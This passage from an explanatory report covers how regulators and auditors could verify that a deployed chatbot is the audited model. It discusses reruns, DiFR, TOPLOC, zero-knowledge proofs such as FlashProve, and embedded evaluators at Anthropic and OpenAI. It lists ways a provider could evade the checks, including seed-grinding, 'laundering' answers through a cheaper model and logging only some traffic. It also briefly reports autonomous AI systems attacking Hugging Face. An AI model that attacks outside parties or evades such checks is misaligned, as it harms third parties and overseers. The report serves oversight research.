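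Reruns can also reveal faults that a hash of the weights would miss because the weights are unchanged. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented the model from choosing the most likely next word. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

Rerunning a request takes less computing power than answering it the first time. A model generates text one token at a time, but a verifier already has the finished text and can process all of it in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast. Rerunning 1% of requests would therefore take roughly 0.2 to 0.3% of the computing power the company uses to generate answers.

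### Why a rerun may not match

Even with the right weights and seed, the verifier may get a different answer. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers sent the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next token.

The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every result and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

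```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

A GPU keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects its results. The effect is usually tiny, but if two possible next words have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too, because the model builds on what it has already written.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the main cause of nondeterminism is variation in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. The software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had often blamed the GPU's parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable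 order. That explanation was mostly wrong, because a GPU usually gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication.

Batch-invariant inference fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Willison, Thinking Machines published code for this method and used it to run the model Qwen3-8B deterministically. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

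The fixed order prevents some optimisations, so the model runs more slowly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a guide from the software company Morph, puts the overhead at about 34%. Thinking Machines reportedly loses only about 5% on its own training runs, so a company that tunes its software may have a much lower overhead. Exact matches also require the verifier to use the same kind of chip and software as the company, and to replace both whenever the company does.

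### Allowing for small differences

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, allows for small numerical differences between runs. While the model runs, the company records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks whether the results are close enough to the recorded values. TOPLOC's developers reported that it made no false accusations and missed no changes in their tests, and that checking could be up to 100 times faster than producing the original answer.

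*DiFR* disputes part of this result. It found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed small changes such as quantisation. When *DiFR* fitted a threshold to each model, it detected 4-bit copies from the same recorded numbers after only a few tokens, so the problem seems to be the threshold rather than the data.

*DiFR* offers two methods of its own. Token-DiFR needs only the answer and the random seed. Most current software chooses each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise. Here is an invented example in which the chatbot has written "You should call" and then "an" or "a", and is about to choose whom to call:

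| Next word | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambulance | 4.00 | 0.30 | 4.30 |
| doctor | 3.20 | 1.09 | 4.29 |
| pharmacist | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

The model should choose "ambulance". If the log contains "doctor" instead, the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could explain. The gap for "pharmacist" is 3.00, far too large to be a rounding error. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest servers.

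With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method can also detect 8-bit copies of the weights within a few thousand tokens, according to *DiFR*, whereas the rank test by Zhu and colleagues mostly missed them. Token-DiFR did less well when the honest servers used several kinds of GPU. For one model, the basic version then failed to detect that the company was choosing words slightly more randomly than it had promised.

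The company does no extra work for Token-DiFR, but it must either fix the seed in advance or let someone else choose it. Otherwise it could try seeds until the model gave a convenient answer. For the man with chest pains, a 300-token answer might be enough to expose a 4-bit copy, but not a subtler change.

The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal numbers, as TOPLOC does, but first compresses them with a random calculation that the company and the verifier share. It detected 4-bit copies after two tokens. To detect the 8-bit working memory reliably, it needed about 0.3 bytes of extra data per token for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. In the hardest case, where the company and the verifier used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

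Internal numbers show that the audited model processed the text, but another model may have written it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses "laundering" for having a cheaper model write the answer and the genuine one read it to produce the right numbers. Laundering could save a provider money because, by *DiFR*'s own figures, reading a text is three to five times as fast as writing it. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, laundering would cost 30 to 43% as much as an honest answer. *DiFR* is therefore too optimistic in arguing that a cheating provider would still incur the costs it hoped to avoid. Token-DiFR resists laundering because the cheaper model's words would often differ from those the genuine model would choose with the same seed.

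### A proof of one matrix multiplication

A customer of a closed service can't rerun the model because the company keeps the weights private, and often the system prompt and seed too. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

Proving a model's output begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give its two essential properties: it reveals nothing about its contents, and nobody can later open it to show a different value.

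A language model consists largely of matrix multiplications. A tiny model might have four secret weights in a single matrix, with 2 and 1 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second.

1. The company commits to each weight and publishes the four commitments. It uses a type that anyone can add up without opening. From commitments to 2 and 3, for example, a stranger can make a commitment to 5.
2. The input is 5 and 6. The company calculates 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, and sends the verifier both results.
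3. Only now does the verifier choose two random numbers, say 7 and 2. It calculates 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190.
4. The verifier does the same calculation with the sealed weights. It multiplies the first row's commitments by 5 and 6 and adds them, does the same with the second row's, then multiplies the two sums by 7 and 2 and adds those. This gives a commitment to a single number.
5. The company opens that commitment. If it contains 190, the verifier accepts the results.

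If the company had claimed 16 and 40, the verifier would have expected 192, but the commitment can open only to 190. The false results 14 and 46 would pass, since 7 × 14 + 2 × 46 is also 190, but the company would have had to guess the verifier's random numbers in advance to exploit this. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is about two billion and the verifier picks from all the remainders, false results pass about once in two billion attempts.

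The verifier learns nothing new from the number 190, because it had already worked that out from the results. In a full model, each layer's results would reveal information about the weights, so the company commits to those results as well and discloses only the final answer.

This small example saves the verifier no work. Practical systems use a longer series of random challenges, so the verifier needs to examine only a small part of the committed data. The company's software usually derives the challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, which lets anyone check the proof later without talking to the company. For steps other than multiplication and addition, the proof can show that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

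### The largest models with published proofs

Proofs of this kind used to be very slow. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve generates proofs for text from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU.

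Maverick appears to be the largest language model with detailed published proving times. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's largest models have more weights than Maverick.

The figures for FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system from the same month. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an older system.

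| | FlashProve | Sable | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-2-7B |
| Proving time | 221 to 226 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 388 s for one run |
| Verification time | 17 to 21 s | 19 s | 2.4 s |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB | 0.18 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve also takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. FlashProve is much faster than Maverick's size suggests because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

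The three systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test, according to Solberg. FlashProve does not check the random choice of words, and a reply that the company has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stops. But it is unsuitable for secret weights, because an observer could work them out after about 20,000 proofs.

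Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all agree. The software that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. An error in that software could not make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but it might leak the weights.

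### Proving a model that the public does not use

FlashProve and Sable replace the model's calculations with exact whole-number arithmetic, because rounding that changes from run to run is hard to handle in a proof. The result is another quantised model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the disagreement rate was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

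If a company serves the original model but generates proofs with the whole-number version, some of its honest answers will have no valid proof. It can avoid this by serving the whole-number version, but then the auditor should test that version. This need not reduce quality much. Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

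Song proposes leaving the public service unchanged. The system records the model's ordinary calculations, picks some at random and proves that each is correct within the expected rounding. Checking only a sample gives a weaker guarantee. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the calculations in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. In Song's tests, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

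*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method with greater drawbacks. The company commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, then reveals only those along one path through the model and the weights on that path. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12 milliseconds. However, each check covers little of the calculation. It also reveals some of the weights, so the method is a poor choice for a company that wants to keep them secret.

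### Linking the commitment to the audit

A company could commit to a model that nobody has audited and supply a valid proof for every answer, so someone has to establish that the commitment matches the audited weights. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the public file. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, so an outsider can't recompute it.

The auditor could instead require the company to prove each answer during the audit, using the same commitment that it will use in public. If each of the 1,000 test conversations with the health chatbot fits within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, proving them would take a little over two and a half hours on one GPU. The proofs would tie the test results to the committed weights without the auditor seeing those weights.

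The proof covers only the computation from the text that reached the model to the text the model produced, so it doesn't cover a filter that may have changed or blocked the answer afterwards. If the company added a system prompt, the user also needs to know that prompt or have a commitment to it. Song's design includes such a commitment.

Neither reruns nor proofs reveal requests that the company leaves out of its log. It could log a tenth of its traffic, answer that tenth with the audited model and send the rest to another model. To make this risky, the regulator could require the company to give every user a signed receipt for each answer. The regulator would then pose as an ordinary customer to send requests, as with attested servers, and check that its receipts appear in the log.

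Reruns have two further drawbacks. The verifier sees users' conversations, which for a health chatbot may be very private. It also needs a copy of the weights, and every copy is another one that could be stolen. A regulator could reduce both risks by keeping its own computer in a locked room at the company, with no internet connection, and letting only the verdicts out.

A proof avoids handing over the weights but takes far more computation than a rerun. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model. Song specifies that this comparison is with reading a text, which is also what a rerun involves. A verifier could therefore rerun at least 70 requests in the GPU time needed for one proof. If the company will trust a laboratory with its weights, reruns are the better way to check a large sample, and the company can save proofs for disputed answers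 such as the one about the antacid.

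## What an inspection regime for AI models would need

Attestation reports, reruns and proofs help only an inspector who has a reliable reference and the right to demand evidence. The EAC has reference hashes for the voting systems it certifies, but at the end of 2026, no public authority appears to hold such a reference for any major AI service.

### Who holds the reference, who measures, with what and when

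The developer is usually the only organisation that can hash the weights, so it holds the only reference hash. A regulator could get its own without keeping a copy of the model if the laboratory that audits the health chatbot hashed the file it tests and sent the regulator the result. The laboratory could also send hashes of the filters and other settings, since the weights hash alone would not distinguish Anthropic's Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

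The developer also controls most ways of checking which model is running. Outsiders can detect crude substitutions by sending requests as ordinary customers, but more precise checks require access to the company's logs, servers or offices.

An inspector who checks the company's own deployment log is relying on self-report. An inspector who uses a signed report from a chip has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has custody of the server. Rerunning the model on the regulator's own computer avoids both problems, but the regulator needs access to the weights.

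Timing inspections is harder for AI models than for voting machines, because an AI company can change a system prompt twice in a day, while a vote scanner may run one program through several elections. Evidence that the deployed system matches the certified version therefore has to accompany individual answers or come from checks at times the company cannot predict.

### Where the comparison with slot machines fails

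A gambling regulator samples thousands of machines, any of which someone may have altered separately. An AI company copies the same files to all its servers, which are in comparatively few data centres, so a regulator could station inspectors there permanently. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. But unlike a gambler, who can see which machine an inspector has checked, a chatbot user cannot tell which server produced an answer.

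A gaming laboratory receives the program it certifies, and Kansas lets its central computer store complete copies. AI developers have much stronger reasons to refuse to hand over copies of their models, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model anywhere, without its filters.

The largest difference is that AI companies let their own staff and automated systems use new models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise at this stage. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

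A regulator cannot make test purchases of a model that is not for sale. Outsiders can examine such models if the companies agree. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to this for a pilot study by METR, an American nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems similar to that of its own staff. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto them. It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

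The ban on vetoes is an improvement on earlier terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). However, Anthropic redacted nothing from that review.

Redactions can remove most of what a reader would need to check a conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

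METR's assessments also go out of date quickly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. By then those models were almost four months old, and readers could not use the review to judge whatever models Anthropic was running in November.

Deciding whether an assessment of one AI model covers the next resembles extending a type approval to new software. Anthropic argued in 2025 that its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly on the basis of information that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its report.

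For the same review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming assumptions the assessment depended on. METR could not publish the answers. A checklist could easily include a question about whether the public is using the assessed model, but the only evidence for the answer would be the company's word.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

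*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. They therefore cover the models that test purchases miss, but they are not designed to check what the public receives.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. If an engineer told Apollo that the public service was running a different model, Apollo could investigate, but it would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing the claim.

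That engineer might have trouble reaching Apollo. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

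### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls and leaves open the possibility of later legislation. The president also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

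Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the companies committed to independent audits, though the accord is not legally binding. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, so some auditors may already be at work.

None of these arrangements appears to oblige anyone to confirm that the deployed model is the assessed one:

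| Arrangement | Duty to match the deployed model | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None apparent | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | None apparent | Allowed, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Auditors under the accord | None apparent | No public terms found in press reports |

The evaluators could take on this task without new powers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. If Anthropic promised to serve only assessed models, their job would include checking that. If legislation follows the accord, it could also require every developer to log the hash of each model it deploys, which would give auditors a record to check against.

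### One scheme, from audit to spot check

A regulator could assemble an inspection scheme for the health chatbot from methods that already exist in some form:

1. The company declares the configurations it wants to use. It lists one set of weights, two filters, a system prompt, and settings with step-by-step reasoning on or off. This is a proposal for AI, although the EAC already certifies voting systems in specific configurations.
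2. A laboratory tests the exact file that the public will use, in both configurations, with 1,000 secret conversations. Outside testing is existing practice, but testers often receive an earlier version. Linking the results to a hash, as in Attestable Audits, is a prototype.
3. The laboratory sends the hashes to the regulator, which publishes them with the date and the audit's findings. This is a proposal.
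4. The company runs the chatbot on attested servers in a building that an independent organisation controls. Each answer comes with a signed receipt. Companies already sell attested AI services, and Cohere supplies a certificate with each response, but tying those certificates to a regulator's reference is a proposal.
5. Before any change, the company files the new hashes. It may release a new system prompt the same day if the chatbot still passes the ambulance test at the laboratory. New weights or filters need another audit, with a provisional approval of up to 90 days for urgent fixes. Regulators of cars and voting equipment have comparable procedures, but for AI this is a proposal.
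6. The regulator's staff send 300 requests a month from ordinary accounts and check the receipts. They also rerun a random sample of logged requests on a computer in a locked room at the company. Researchers have built prototypes of the reruns, and the inspection programme is a proposal.
7. If a check fails, the company must hand over its logs and explain the difference. The regulator can order it to restore the certified version, and publishes the outcome. This is a proposal.

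Suppose the company passes the audit in March. In June its servers are overloaded, so an engineer sends 2% of requests to a cheaper 4-bit copy on ordinary servers. About six of that month's 300 test requests should come back without a valid receipt, and the chance that none reaches the copy is 0.2%. The regulator asks for the logs of the failed requests and reruns them with the audited weights. The new outputs don't match the logged ones, and the company admits the change.

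The engineer in this example was not trying to deceive anyone, but a company intent on fraud might forge the attestation reports in step 4. To guard against this, the scheme puts the servers in someone else's building and adds reruns. It does not cover models that only the company's staff use.

### Two surveys of what is feasible

Scher and Thiergart studied how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. To show that an evaluation is authentic, they suggested running the same code and weights in a trusted execution environment during evaluation and deployment. They expected minimal versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Most of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used.

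Tracking every copy of a deployed model is particularly difficult because the inspector has to know about all the computers running it. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing the weights from leaving a data centre and watching that data centre closely. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have strong precedent and can test many kinds of claim. OpenAI's restrictions on conversations with its employees therefore limit one of the few methods that need no new technology.

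In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. The rating measures whether the underlying technology exists, not whether it would work as part of a regulatory regime. The result holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have no more than moderate capabilities. Ansari found no method adequate against a company backed by a highly capable state.

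An identity check is needed mainly because the company may not cooperate, so the figure of 15 out of 20 is little evidence of how well a check would detect fraud. It is more encouraging for catching mistakes. The ratings are also partly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five, and was more cautious about the other two, both verification methods.

New hardware might remove some of the obstacles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls everything passing in and out. The enclosure would erase its secret keys if someone tried to open it. The second processor could confirm which model the chip is running, or block models that lack specified safeguards. Developers could also encrypt weights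 so that only approved devices can use them.

Such an enclosure would make attacks on today's servers much harder, since several of them require access to the connection between the processor and its memory. But the design still has unsolved technical problems, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could write the rules in the second processor. If the AI company wrote them, the hardware would enforce the company's own standard.

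### Strict matching or supervision of the developer

Strict matching, as in Attestable Audits, allows a server to run only the audited model. Scher and Thiergart also favour identical code and weights for authentic evaluations. A strict match prevents a company that wants to release an update from deciding for itself that the change is too small to matter.

Strict matching delays updates, however. If an audit takes three weeks and the company improves its model every week, the public will always use an outdated version with known faults.

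Apollo Research favours closer supervision of the developer. It argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, so inspectors need to see how the company monitors its systems and responds to problems. Anthropic likewise wants evaluators to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models. UN Regulation 156 takes a similar approach to car software. Supervision can cover internal use and does not delay every update, but inspectors may miss a change that the developer has wrongly classified as harmless.

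Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that either kind of auditing has the claims and methods it needs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. If so, matching hashes would show that the public has the certified model, but nobody would know how to measure that model's most serious risks. The objection is weaker for narrow claims, such as how often the health chatbot recommends an ambulance.

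A supervisor needs to know which model was running on a given day to tell whether an approved update caused a later accident. Regulators should require developers to file a hash for every version they deploy, including internally, even if only a few changes need prior approval. Filing a hash costs almost nothing and doesn't delay releases.

### Sanctions and rights of entry

Gaming regulators can enforce their checks because casinos need a licence. Nevada law lets state agents inspect premises where gambling takes place or where companies make gaming equipment, and seize equipment for examination. AI regulators have weaker powers of inspection, although some of their fines are large:

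| Who checks | Access | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada gaming regulators | Entry to premises, inspection and seizure | Fines and loss of the licence |
| European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Can demand documents and access to the model, including source code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model |
| California, under SB 53 | The law creates no inspectors | Up to $1 million per violation |
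| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company has agreed to | Publishing their findings |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission no express right to enter a data centre to examine a general-purpose model. California's law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published test results for one model but served users a different one might break that rule, but the state would have to learn of the substitution before it could enforce the law.

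Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also cited METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The later agreement that Anthropic cannot veto reports partly answers the objection about authority, since a damaging report could hurt the company. But no law appears to require Anthropic to keep METR, whereas a bank cannot lawfully remove its supervisors.

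A right of entry would also help with models that only employees use. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check the record. They discuss it as a way to detect forbidden training, but it could also reveal undeclared models in use. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips can supply 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the company's logs account for only 230,000, the remaining 10,000 could keep another model running on about 400 chips around the clock. The chips may also have been idle, so inspectors would need to examine the chips as well as the logs. They would also need a list of every data centre the company uses, because an undeclared model could be running in one they have never visited.
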